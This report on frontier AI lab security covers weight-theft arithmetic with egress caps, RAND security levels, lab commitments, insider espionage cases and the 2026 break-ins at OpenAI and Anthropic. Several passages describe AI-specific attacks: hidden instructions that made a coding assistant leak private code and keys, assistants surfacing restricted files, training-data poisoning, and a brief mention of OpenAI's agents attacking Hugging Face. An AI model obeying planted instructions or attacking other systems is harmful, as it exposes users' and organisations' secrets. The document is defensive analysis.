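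The paper calls this 16-fold compression because the original model uses two bytes per parameter. The hypothetical model uses only one, so compressing it to the same number of bits per parameter would shrink it about sevenfold. The paper also suggests that a much larger model might shrink to a tenth of a bit per parameter, which would be 80-fold compression for the hypothetical model. The evidence for that suggestion is weaker because it comes from how closely the compressed numbers match the originals, not from testing a restored model.

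| Hypothetical case | Size of file | Days at 10 GB a day | Chance of finishing unnoticed | Daily cap needed to restore 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 1,000 GB | 100 | 37% | 10 GB |
| Sevenfold, as shown on a small model | 144 GB | 14 | 87% | 1.4 GB |
| 80-fold, speculative | 12.5 GB | 1.25 | 99% | 0.125 GB |

The defender can regain the lost time by lowering the cap, but only until the cap starts to block paying customers. If each customer receives 5,000 words a day at six bytes a word, or 30 kilobytes, a 10-gigabyte cap is enough for about 330,000 customers and a 1.4-gigabyte cap for about 48,000. Pictures, speech and video use far more data than text. A one-megabyte image uses as much data as a day's text for 33 such customers.

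This arithmetic helps explain a dispute among the experts RAND consulted. Some called limits on output incredibly useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Both groups could be right about different services. A lab that sells only text can set a cap that customers rarely notice and that still delays a thief by weeks, but a lab that streams video from the same machines probably can't.

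A thief could rarely use the whole cap, so the theft would usually take longer than in the example. Brown and colleagues assume that he has to hide the stolen data inside ordinary-looking answers to accounts he controls. If that left him a tenth of the cap, every time in the table would be ten times longer. The example also understates some risks. A large service runs many copies of a model, and a thief who had got into several machines could take a different part of the file from each, so the lab has to limit the total flow as well as the flow from each machine. An insider who can plug in a storage device avoids the network cap altogether.

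Brown and colleagues conclude that compression could cut the time needed for some thefts from months to days, under their own assumptions about traffic and detection. Nobody has shown this for a frontier model, but a cautious lab should still base its cap on outgoing data on the smallest useful copy of its model rather than the original file. It also needs people or software to monitor for theft, because a cap only slows the theft. Brown and colleagues prefer a watermark as a defence, which is a hidden pattern in the weights that identifies a stolen copy. It's cheap and reasonably robust, but it can't recover the copy.

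### What the labs promise, and against whom

When RAND published its framework in 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI both had policies that based the precautions for a model on its dangers. RAND observed that these policies did not yet include concrete plans for security measures. Anthropic has since published much more detail, enough to show which thieves its promises cover.

Anthropic's current protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), cover both misuse of the model and theft of its weights. Anthropic introduced them with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, the company says it aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

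The security standard does not cover some important attackers. It originally excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. On 14 May 2025, the month the protections took effect, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state has compromised. Anthropic called this change to one footnote a minor revision, but it removed a kind of attacker that RAND's experts broadly agreed was a serious risk. The new wording also leaves room for dispute about outside companies, because a senior executive at a cloud provider whose machines hold the weights could arguably count as a sophisticated insider.

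Despite the similar names, a lab could therefore meet the ASL-3 security standard in full and still fall short of RAND's SL3. SL3 is meant to stop insiders as well as criminal gangs, whereas ASL-3 does not require protection against the most capable insiders.

The measures Anthropic described in October 2024 are sensible. Nobody would have permanent, high-level access to the weights. An employee who needed access would have to give a reason, use a physical security key and get a colleague's approval, and would then receive only temporary permission. Research tools would work without direct access to the weights. Anthropic said many of its planned security measures were already in place but described the plans as non-binding. An outsider can't tell from a list like this how well the controls work.

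#### Plans and recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 for some future models, including those that could replace the rare specialists needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons and those that could automate AI research. Anthropic does not promise SL4 for its own models, and says of the industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For the weapons case, it plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses. For automated research, it plans ambitious security projects and much closer monitoring of its internal work.

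Anthropic argues that if careful labs stopped while others went ahead, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace. This argument partly holds for theft. If five labs have equally capable models, a spy can target the least protected one, and expensive security at the other four does little for the public. The argument fails when one lab has a model that no other lab can match, because whether a spy can steal a model that capable then depends on that lab's security. Anthropic's policy makes an exception for roughly this case. If Anthropic has clear evidence of a significant lead in highly capable models, it commits to delaying development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has that lead.

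In the roadmap, Anthropic aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. By January 2027, it wants central records of all its critical development work, which AI systems would search for signs of theft or sabotage. Anthropic can revise these goals, and it has redacted parts of the public version to avoid helping attackers. That is a fair reason, but the redactions mean outsiders must rely on Anthropic's word for much of its progress.

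ProtoThema reports that OpenAI responded publicly to criticism in December 2026 by saying that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. OpenAI didn't say which attackers those layers should stop. Anthropic is easier to criticise partly because it has named attackers it can't promise to stop, but that candour shouldn't count against it in a comparison with OpenAI.

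### The December ratings

In early December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both rated at or slightly below SL3. These ratings are judgements rather than certifications, because RAND did not design its levels as a formal standard. Reuters could not independently verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

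Even so, the ratings are plausible. Neither company disputed them in its reply, as reported by ProtoThema. Anthropic said that protection against advanced state hackers needed more investment, and that industry and government had to cooperate on it as a matter of national security. The ratings also resemble Thiergart's estimate from May 2025 that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, a few might have some SL4 measures, and others were much further behind. She stressed that this was her own impression. If both assessments are about right, the two leading companies made some progress in eighteen months, while their models became far more valuable to thieves.

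The public argument is now mostly about who should be responsible for the next step in security. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, a summary of the Financial Times article, reports that Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the US National Security Agency, said the labs had room to do far more and called for requirements that would make them do it. Brianna Rosen, the former White House official who put the labs below SL3, emphasized government help more, including access to secret threat assessments and specialist expertise. These positions are compatible, because a lab doesn't need secret intelligence to reduce the number of people who can copy its weights, but it may well need some to know how a foreign agency would try to reach them.

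### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

Whether model weights have already been stolen depends partly on what counts as theft. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and within weeks the weights were circulating freely online. RAND counts this as a known, irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time. It says there was arguably a second such leak, which the head of the French company Mistral confirmed in January 2024.

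Meta had already given out copies of LLaMA's weights before they leaked, and the most likely source is someone who received a copy legitimately and shared it without permission. The leak was a security failure, but not a theft in the sense of an intruder taking the weights. No theft of that kind has been confirmed for frontier weights. Better defences around Meta's own servers would not have prevented the leak. Meta could have kept the weights and let researchers use the model remotely, though this would have somewhat limited their research.

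A lack of confirmed thefts would be only weak evidence that labs are secure. RAND notes that most campaigns by advanced attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of major state operations they knew of had never become public. A thief who copies weights also leaves the original in place, so the lab may not notice the theft.

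The public can't check some other claims of theft. TIME's *Exclusive Report* describes an April 2025 study by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. Gladstone said it had learned of an attack on a top American technology company's AI data centre in which someone stole intellectual property. It did not identify the company or say what was stolen, so the case may not have involved weights.

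### Is SL5 worth the cost?

Thiergart argues that once models can do the work of highly skilled people, they will be among the most valuable resources on earth, and states will likely mount top-priority operations to steal them. Only SL5 is meant to withstand such operations. She helps lead a task force of about 40 people from across the industry that wants American labs to have the option of SL5 by about 2028. That role gives her an obvious interest in the idea, but her basic argument is sound, because a lab should expect a hostile state to spend heavily on getting a model that would be worth billions to it.

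One objection is that theft matters less if rivals catch up, because a state that already has a comparable model gains little from stealing another. Thiergart replies that close competition makes sabotage more tempting, since even a short interruption could decide who leads when AI systems begin to speed up AI research. This worry is reasonable, but it supports SL5 only indirectly, because RAND's scale measures protection against theft. A completely isolated network would also make tampering harder, but it wouldn't protect a data centre's power supply or cooling. TIME reports Gladstone's claim that one attack costing $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months or more. Gladstone redacted the details, so outsiders can't judge the claim.

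The drawbacks of tighter security are easier to see. Strict isolation makes it slower to move code and data in and out, and strict compartmentalisation keeps researchers from learning from each other. Thiergart herself expects the extreme compartmentalisation common in US government programmes to be prohibitively expensive for AI companies. She adds that many of their technical staff are not US citizens and that government security clearances take too long. Rosen, whom World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高* identifies as research director of a policy institute, also said that tighter security would slow the companies down and have a real economic cost. A lab that tightened its security alone might lose its lead to a less careful one.

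It's also unclear whether SL5 can work for a model that the public uses. RAND's design keeps weights on an isolated network "except for production use". That exception is large for a company that earns its money from production use. RAND recommends developing special hardware that would hold the weights and return only answers. Thiergart's open questions include whether a lab could continue to run models for users at SL5. Some of RAND's experts doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

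Anthropic's experience gives some support to both sides. In May 2026, after early discussions, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, when it thought very powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security and run real workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity. It now plans to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". This progress was faster than it had expected, but Anthropic hasn't published how much productivity it lost. It also did not concentrate on equally strong physical security, so the prototypes may still be vulnerable to someone with physical access to the machines.

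The evidence for preparing for SL5 is much stronger than the evidence for applying it to every model now. Isolating most current products would harm them more than it would benefit the public. An unreleased model with dangerous skills is different because it has no customers yet, so a lab can isolate it at lower cost. Labs could start with such models while engineers find out whether secure hardware can support a public service.

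Companies have to prepare before they have that answer, though, because data centres take years to plan and build. Gladstone warned in 2025 that companies could end up with dozens of sites that they can't upgrade to the necessary level of security. It had visited only one data centre, so the number is speculative. But a company that leaves physical security out of a building's design may be unable to add enough later, however much it spends.

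## Protecting research knowledge from insiders and spies

A lab could keep its model weights on a completely isolated network and still leak the method that produced them. The method is in source code, design documents, chat messages, slides and people's memories, and many of the staff need it to do their jobs. An engineer could give much of it away over dinner by explaining to a friend from a rival company why the last training run went well.

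In a RAND study published on 20 July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name four properties that affect how hard an algorithmic insight is to protect: its complexity, the number of people who need it, the forms it takes, and how much outsiders can infer from the finished product. A complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, so a thief would have to copy a lot of material, while a tuning trick may fit in two sentences. Small insights can also be the most important. The attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind modern language models, is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

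A technique is also more attractive to a thief if it works in many kinds of model rather than in a single product. It is hardly worth stealing if competitors will discover it for themselves within weeks.

Weights are also easier to isolate than insights. From SL2 upwards, a lab keeps weights only on servers and never on laptops, which rules out many attacks. But researchers have to read, discuss and rewrite insights every day, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think isolating insights completely may be impossible.

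### How research secrets get out

The study draws on a workshop in May 2025 and follow-up interviews. Twenty specialists, half of them in person, judged which attack vectors each class of attacker could use to get a lab's secrets. The final list has 44 vectors in nine categories. RAND carried over 38 from its earlier work on protecting model weights and added six: watching or listening from outside a building, hiding a microphone or camera inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, drawing secrets out in conversation, learning them from former employees, and poisoning a model's training data so that it later leaks them. Five of the six can succeed without anyone breaking into a computer.

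| Category | Vectors for weights (2024) | Vectors for insights (2026) | Example for insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 3 | Exploiting out-of-date software on a researcher's workstation |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | 3 | Finding an access key that someone left in shared code |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 2 | Forging a login |
| Bypassing the access control system | 3 | 2 | Reading a forgotten copy in an old chat log |
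| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 5 | Getting a coding assistant to reveal restricted code |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 7 | Asking a researcher well-prepared questions at a conference |
| Difficult access to data or networks | 3 | 9 | Hiding a microphone in a meeting room |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | 9 | Reading a screen in a shared office |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | Setting up a fake research partnership |

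The net increase is six, but some categories shrank, so RAND must have merged or moved some older entries. The top four categories, which mostly concern software and logins, fell from 15 entries to 10, while human intelligence, difficult access and physical access together rose from 15 to 25. The number of routes doesn't measure risk, but the specialists also consistently treated human intelligence, which means getting secrets by recruiting, pressuring or deceiving people, as the most urgent threat.

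Spies can learn research secrets through elicitation, which means starting a friendly technical conversation and steering it towards what they want to know. AI researchers are used to discussing their work, and they may not know which details their employer regards as secret. A researcher may therefore never realise that she has revealed something, and the spy doesn't have to steal anything.

Information can also leak through what is visible in an office. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which friendly hackers walked around 46 companies in eight countries, looking for sensitive information in plain sight. They found some in 91% of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. The experiment is a decade old and wasn't done at AI labs, but any open-plan office with whiteboards has the same weakness.

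The expert ratings should be read with some caution. Participants answered yes or no on whether each attack was feasible, and the researchers converted the totals to a five-point scale. A high score therefore means that many participants thought an attack could work, not that they thought it was likely to succeed. Only one of the 20 participants was listed as an expert in AI research, so the group was well placed to judge how spies operate, but less so to judge how much a given precaution would slow a research team.

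### Compartments, level by level

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues organise their defence around compartmentalisation, in which each person or system can access only the knowledge their work requires. A lab might separate the design of new models from the preparation of training data, for example, or current products from future plans. A thief who gets into one compartment can then steal only what it contains, and fewer employees know enough to reveal everything.

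The study defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, one for each of the five classes of attacker. Each level includes the ones below it and assumes that the measures RAND's scale for weights requires at the same level are in place.

| Level | Compartments | Other measures | Cost to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | None | Experimental models off the public internet; software that detects intruders on important machines | Very low |
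| ISL2 | Informal: teams share sensitive work only with people who need it | Access by role; encrypted laptops; exit procedures for leavers; protection for staff who report security problems | Low; people sometimes have to ask |
| ISL3 | Formal: codenames, with access lists that software enforces | Temporary administrator rights; no personal devices or USB drives; background checks; monitoring for unusual behaviour | Noticeable delays and less flexibility |
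| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment | Two people needed to open the most sensitive material; no Wi-Fi; approval for foreign travel; searches on leaving | High; changes where and how people work |
| ISL5 | Separate buildings, staff and suppliers | Government-style clearance; no remote work; possibly housing on site | Severe; security comes before keeping work going |

The first two levels are close to ordinary good practice, and many labs may already meet them. ISL3 is roughly what defence contractors already do. From ISL4, the rules also cover parts of employees' private lives. Staff with access to the most sensitive work must report relationships that could expose them to pressure, and the lab reviews any of their papers and social media posts that might touch on secrets. Labs have already dismissed staff over outside contacts, so employees have reason to care how such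 rules are written and who applies them.

Some measures could also interfere with research. At ISL4, a lab plants "canary traps", slightly altered versions of a training recipe or document, each given to different people. If one version turns up at a competitor, the lab can tell whose copy leaked. But an honest researcher might work from an altered version, so the lab would have to choose changes that don't affect her results.

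ISL5 bars people in the most sensitive compartments from access to any other, yet AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from several areas. It also limits some insights to people with clearance from a single country. That would exclude many of the technical staff who, as Thiergart pointed out, are not US citizens.

The experts agreed about the lowest levels and the danger from insiders, but disagreed about physical protection. Some with backgrounds in conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding against radio signals were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world thought them essential against foreign states. Both sides generally accepted that strict measures would improve security but would be expensive and reduce productivity. They differed over whether a particular lab's secrets were valuable enough to justify the measures.

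### A researcher, a repository and an assistant

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate how compartments work with a hypothetical lab where one team has developed a training recipe that saves hundreds of millions of dollars in computing. Dr Chen, on another team, is choosing which training data to prepare next and needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data.

With no controls, she asks a colleague, who pastes the entire recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read. She then downloads it to her laptop. Anyone who breaks into that laptop or any of those people's Slack accounts can now take the recipe, and nobody knows how many copies exist.

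At ISL1 the lab encrypts its systems and logs their use, but any employee who can log in can still open the repository that holds the recipe. At ISL2 Dr Chen can't open it by default. Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary that answers her question without giving the recipe. At ISL3 the summary goes through a monitored channel, which raises an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged anything. At ISL4 two people have to approve the transfer, and her copy carries a hidden mark that identifies it. At ISL5 she doesn't know who works on the recipe. An administrator passes on her request, and she receives the summary on a storage device in a supervised handover.

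The summary is an example of least privilege, which means giving people only the access they need for a task. Dr Chen receives only an answer because that is all she needs for hers.

Suppose the summary isn't enough and she has to read one folder of test results in the other team's repository. The lab could give her read-only access to that folder from a company laptop for seven days. The system would record her reason, log each file she opened and when, and end the access automatically. RAND's ISL3 benchmark requires expiring permissions of this kind for administrators, and they suit ordinary readers just as well.

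The narrow permission limits what a thief could take if he stole Dr Chen's password, and the expiry date limits how long he could use it. The log could show that her account opened 400 files for a task that needed 12, and it helps the lab work out afterwards what it has lost, but it doesn't stop the thief. None of these controls affects what Dr Chen remembers from the files she has read.

If an internal AI assistant that searches the lab's files has wider access than the employee using it, it can quote code from a repository that the employee isn't allowed to open. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn about this kind of leak, which can happen without any bad intent. Training the assistant on restricted code creates a similar problem, because the lab can't reliably check permissions on something the model has already learned. From ISL2 up, a lab therefore has to review any use of sensitive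 insights as training data and keep the resulting model inside the same security boundary as those insights.

A safer assistant can read only what its user can read, but it still makes unnecessary access more dangerous. Suppose Dr Chen's account can open 20,000 documents because nobody has ever trimmed her access, and 40 of them describe the recipe. At two minutes per document, she would need about 667 hours, or roughly four months of full-time work, to look through them all. The assistant could find and summarise the 40 in seconds, even if she didn't know where to look.

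An ordinary keyword search would also save her most of those four months if she knew the right words. A codename protects well against that kind of search, but much less well against an assistant that can respond to a request such as "find anything that explains why our training got cheaper".

The best protection is to limit each person's account to the documents they need. If Dr Chen's account can open only 500 documents, the lab's AI assistant can search only those when it answers her. It should check her access each time, so that if she has seven days' access to some test results, it stops using them when that time is up. The lab should then delete or lock any saved chats that quote the results. The log should name Dr Chen and list the files behind each answer, because a log that records only that "the assistant" opened them won't help anyone find a spy.

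Even an AI assistant with correct permissions can pass secrets to an outsider. In 2025 researchers showed that hidden instructions could make GitHub's Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, leak code and access keys from a victim's private repositories. Labs therefore have to control where an assistant can send information as well as what it can read.

### OpenAI's shared repository

In November 2026, Reuters reported in a story carried by NDTV that OpenAI's shared code repository was dense and complicated enough to have deterred some would-be attackers. AI agents can now sift through that much material, so the complexity may offer less protection than it once did. Hacktron's researchers had reached the same repository in July.

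Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that staff had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some took their concerns to senior leaders and the board, and came to think management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Besides the shared code, they worried about research documents on GitHub and Slack, where a determined intruder might find crucial information.

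In its reply, as reported by NDTV, OpenAI said that it had restricted access to sensitive work, and one of Reuters' five sources agreed. The company said that it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools, under a security chief who joined in October 2024. It also said that it keeps much of its most sensitive work outside the shared repository.

Both accounts could be true, since staff could have had overly broad access for years before OpenAI moved its most valuable work elsewhere. Reuters' sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't check who could read what, then or now. OpenAI disputed how much the repository contained but not that it was shared, so the sources' account is decent evidence of broad access, though not evidence that a spy used that access.

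The 2023 intrusion shows the risk of broad access more directly. If the hacker reached only company-wide Slack channels, as OpenAI said, then every employee could read details of GPT-4 that were worth stealing, and the most junior employee's login would have been enough to get them. The Slack channel in Dr Chen's story is similar.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo that year titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". The title was a warning that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. He shared the memo with some board members after the intrusion. Nothing in Reuters' account connects the 2023 hacker with China.

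### The Google conviction

The best-documented insider case is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes the evidence from the trial.

While working at Google, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks.

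The files described the chips, networking equipment and software that Google uses to train and run large models. They contained no model weights and mostly did not cover the training techniques at the centre of RAND's study. They still show how little data a valuable secret can take up. At 3,000 characters a page, 2,000 pages of plain text come to about 6 megabytes, less than a thousandth of one day's allowance under the 10-gigabyte egress limit in the earlier example. Diagrams would add to that, but the total would probably still be too small to trigger a cap designed to protect weights.

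Other controls might have caught Ding's uploads. At ISL3, a lab labels sensitive files and blocks attempts to copy them to cloud storage it doesn't manage. Other software monitors for changes in how each employee uses data. Checks on departing staff would have come too late, because Ding had finished the uploads months before he left.

An FBI official called the verdict the first conviction on economic espionage charges related to AI. According to the US Department of Justice, the evidence also showed that Ding intended to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government. But the department didn't say in its announcement that he gave the files to anyone else, or that any company built a supercomputer from them. The verdict doesn't establish how much China gained from the theft.

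### The recorder charge

The case against Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, is at a much earlier stage, and the following details are allegations. According to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*, which summarises the Justice Department's criminal complaint, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder on 30 September 2026, plugged into a USB port behind the television in an executive conference room and disguised with toilet paper. Investigators believe someone had put it there about two days earlier. Executives used the room to discuss research, products and dealings with government agencies.

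Prosecutors say cameras recorded Alfozan several times near the room, which he had no permission to enter. They say he went in on 5 October and checked behind the television. Later that day, company security staff found a second, similar device in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building. Agents arrested him on 9 October. He faces one charge of intercepting or trying to intercept spoken communications with an electronic device, which carries up to five years in prison.

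The complaint also alleges that he prepared by using an internal productivity tool to look up meeting rooms, executives' whereabouts and meetings with outside partners. Reuters reports that he allegedly used an AI tool for OpenAI employees to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Investigators also link him to a chatbot account that is associated with his spouse and allegedly contained questions about building and hiding recording equipment.

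If the allegations are true, the assistant did for him what it could do for Dr Chen. Each document about a room booking or a trip might have seemed harmless by itself, but a spy could use them together to work out where and when to listen. Neither account suggests that the assistant gave him anything he wasn't allowed to read. Least privilege would have helped only if the lab had decided that most engineers don't need to see executives' travel plans.

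A hidden recorder also bypasses nearly every control on files, since it can capture a decision before anyone writes it down. Regular searches of meeting rooms are a better defence. The device at OpenAI was apparently in place for about two days. Another of RAND's examples, the Soviet bug in a carved wooden seal at the US embassy in Moscow, went undiscovered from 1945 to 1952.

Alfozan allegedly had contact with a Saudi royal, but the complaint doesn't establish that the Saudi government directed or took part in the alleged recording. The authorities also have not publicly shown that any recording reached a foreign government.

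### Speed against security

Labs have good reasons to let their researchers talk freely. Machine learning developed in universities, where scientists discussed their methods openly, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep some of that culture to attract staff and encourage new ideas. A researcher who can read about another team's failed experiments doesn't have to repeat them. If she has to request access to each one, she may never find out that the relevant ones exist.

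The opposing argument is that the same openness gives rivals a lab's results. Algorithmic improvements reduce the computing power a model needs so quickly that a competitor who stole a year's worth of them could save a great deal of money on chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models reportedly competed with leading American ones on several tests after training with about a tenth of the computing power. They attribute this efficiency at least partly to better algorithms.

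That example supports both sides. It shows that know-how can do much to make up for a shortage of hardware, which is why a spy would want to steal that know-how. But it also shows that capable rivals can develop or copy good techniques without breaking in, so secrecy may only delay them.

A rough calculation shows how the two arguments trade off. If a lab cares only about its lead over competitors, a precaution pays for itself when

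cut in the yearly chance of a leak > months of research lost per year ÷ months of lead that a leak would cost.

Suppose a leak would shorten the lab's lead by six months. Rules that slow research by 1% set the lab back about 0.12 months a year, so to break even they must cut the chance of a leak by two percentage points. Rules that slow research by 10% set it back 1.2 months and must cut the chance by 20 points. Nobody has good figures for any of this, but the comparison suggests why need-to-know sharing is an easy choice and ISL4 is a hard one. Shelf life also matters, because if competitors would find the technique in a month anyway, even the 1% rules would have to cut the risk by 12 points.

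The calculation leaves out harm to people outside the lab. Some techniques applied after training are cheap enough for a small team to use on a public model, and they could make dangerous skills easier to get. A lab that counts only its own losses will protect such techniques too little. It may also overprotect harmless techniques whose spread would benefit the public. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues decline to say which insights labs should keep secret. That is reasonable for a security manual, but it leaves the hardest decision to companies with a commercial interest in it.

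Competition pushes labs towards speed. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even against the country's greatest adversaries. His description fits the complaints Reuters heard from other staff. But OpenAI's priorities may have changed over the summer, after its agents attacked Hugging Face and Hacktron got into its systems. According to NDTV, the executive Thibault Sottiaux took charge of securing the company's internal systems, and in August he moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure.

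The figure comes from one unnamed person, and a quarter is hard to judge without knowing the total. If the figure is right, it is better evidence of a change than any public statement, because it means OpenAI gave up product work for security. After Reuters asked for comment, the company announced that it was planning its "next internal security sprint". Engineers can split up a repository or restrict an assistant in a sprint, but keeping permissions narrow takes longer because someone has to review them whenever a researcher changes projects.

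## Break-ins through forums and business software

Staff also build up access outside the repository, through their everyday accounts and office tools. Someone who breaks into a public help forum or a sales database may be able to use its connections to reach more sensitive systems, even if the forum or database itself contains nothing a spy wants. Two security firms did this to leading labs in 2026. In July, Hacktron started at OpenAI's public forum and reached employees' accounts and internal code. In October, Cathedral Systems told Anthropic that it had entered the company's internal systems through other companies' software.

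Both firms submitted their findings to bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws in a company's systems. Each lab says some of the work fell outside its programme's rules.

### How one login leads to another

Single sign-on lets people use one account for several services. When an OpenAI customer signs in to the company's forum, the forum sends her browser to OpenAI's login service, which checks her password and confirms to the forum who she is. The forum never receives the password, so a thief who breaks into the forum can't steal it there. But single sign-on also connects a public website to much more valuable accounts, and if the login service has a fault, someone who controls the forum may be able to get into them.

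After a user logs in, the site gives her browser a session token, a long string of characters that the browser sends with each request so that she doesn't have to enter her password again. Anyone who has the token can act as her until it expires or the site cancels it. A code sent to her phone usually doesn't prevent this, because the site asks for it only at login. Servers often store these tokens, so a thief who breaks into a server with no confidential documents may still get access to many accounts.

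A connected application is a program that a user has allowed to act for her in another service. An engineer might connect OpenAI's coding agent Codex to GitHub so that it can read and edit her team's code. Someone who takes over her Codex account can then read and edit that code without breaking into GitHub.

Supplier risk is the chance that a weakness in another company's product will harm the lab that uses it. Labs buy software for sales and personnel records, and those products contain components from other suppliers that the labs may never have heard of.

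### From OpenAI's forum to its code

OpenAI's forum runs on Discourse, software that another company supplies and hosts. According to *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026), Hacktron considered Discourse itself a hard target, so on 23 July it began examining how the forum handled uploaded pictures. It found a flaw in a component from another supplier. The component's developers had changed the faulty code a year earlier, but the fix had not reached the version the forum used.

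Early on 25 July, Hacktron took control of the forum's server and reported the problem to OpenAI a few hours later. That afternoon it used a fault in OpenAI's own sign-in system to get into several employees' ChatGPT and Codex accounts. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* adds that session tokens from the forum's server helped with this step. Hacktron then used one employee's Codex account, which had access to GitHub, to open a pull request (a proposed change to code) in OpenAI's main repository. It stopped there, less than 72 hours after it began looking at the forum. OpenAI confirmed a fix that night.

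Hacktron says it could also have reached other services that employees had connected, including Slack and email. Mohan Pedhapati, one of its researchers, said the team could see what users were discussing with ChatGPT, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. Hacktron says it chose a harmless pull request as proof to avoid learning anything sensitive. Outsiders can't check how much Hacktron looked at, but the break-in itself is well supported, because OpenAI fixed a fault on its side and paid $6,500, and Discourse published a security warning.

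OpenAI said it paid only for the fault in its own system, because its bounty programme explicitly excluded tests of the forum. Taking over the forum was therefore an intrusion from OpenAI's point of view, even though Hacktron meant well. Hacktron also entered employees' accounts after reporting the problem, to show how serious it was. Using its own test accounts would have spared the employees, but would not have shown that the route led to OpenAI's code.

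Hacktron had a commercial interest in an impressive result. It sells security products and services, and according to CBS News it hoped to get access to one of OpenAI's more capable, less restricted cyber models.

### Anthropic's sales and personnel software

Cathedral is a start-up founded by former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, a US government cost-cutting office that has since closed. Cathedral told Anthropic about its findings in early October, according to Inc. Russia. The Washington Post later reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report, which is the main source for the company's account.

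Anthropic says the researchers first spent several days trying and failing to break into its own software. They then turned to business software from other suppliers. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Cathedral said its AI agents needed less than 12 hours to find paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. Some of the messages reportedly concerned Anthropic's advanced models. The public doesn't know which suppliers were involved or how the flaws worked.

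Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a "limited set" of its sales, personnel and IT systems. It said Cathedral had reached business contacts and basic account records, but not customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights. *Hackeo a Anthropic* (Big Bang News, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not confirm the types of data on Cathedral's list.

The two accounts may still be compatible. Personnel systems typically contain salaries and job offers, and "IT systems" could include Slack. Someone can also find a path to a document without reading it. The main uncertainty is how much research discussion Cathedral could see. Those discussions matter far more to a rival lab than a list of sales contacts.

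#### The dispute over the rules

Anthropic accuses Cathedral of breaking the bounty programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral says in its report that it kept its access to a minimum, in line with industry practice. That doesn't answer the accusation, because a tester can look at very little and still leave some of it out of the report. The lab has to know everywhere the testers went to be sure it has closed every route.

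Anthropic also says that Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* quotes an unnamed senior official in the Trump administration who took the opposite view, saying that if such a new company could do this, the Chinese might not be far behind. A capable state could very plausibly follow the same route. Whether it would learn anything important depends on the contents of the Slack messages and transcripts, which outsiders can't judge.

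Cathedral and Anthropic both have a stake in how the break-in is described. Cathedral sells cybersecurity to the US government, has raised $160 million and recently won contracts with three federal agencies, so an alarming report is good advertising. OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main rivals, announced in early November that Cathedral's researchers would help test its defences. Cathedral's chief executive, Gavin Kliger, praised OpenAI for "setting an important example", according to TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'*. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, so it had an interest in making the break-in sound minor.

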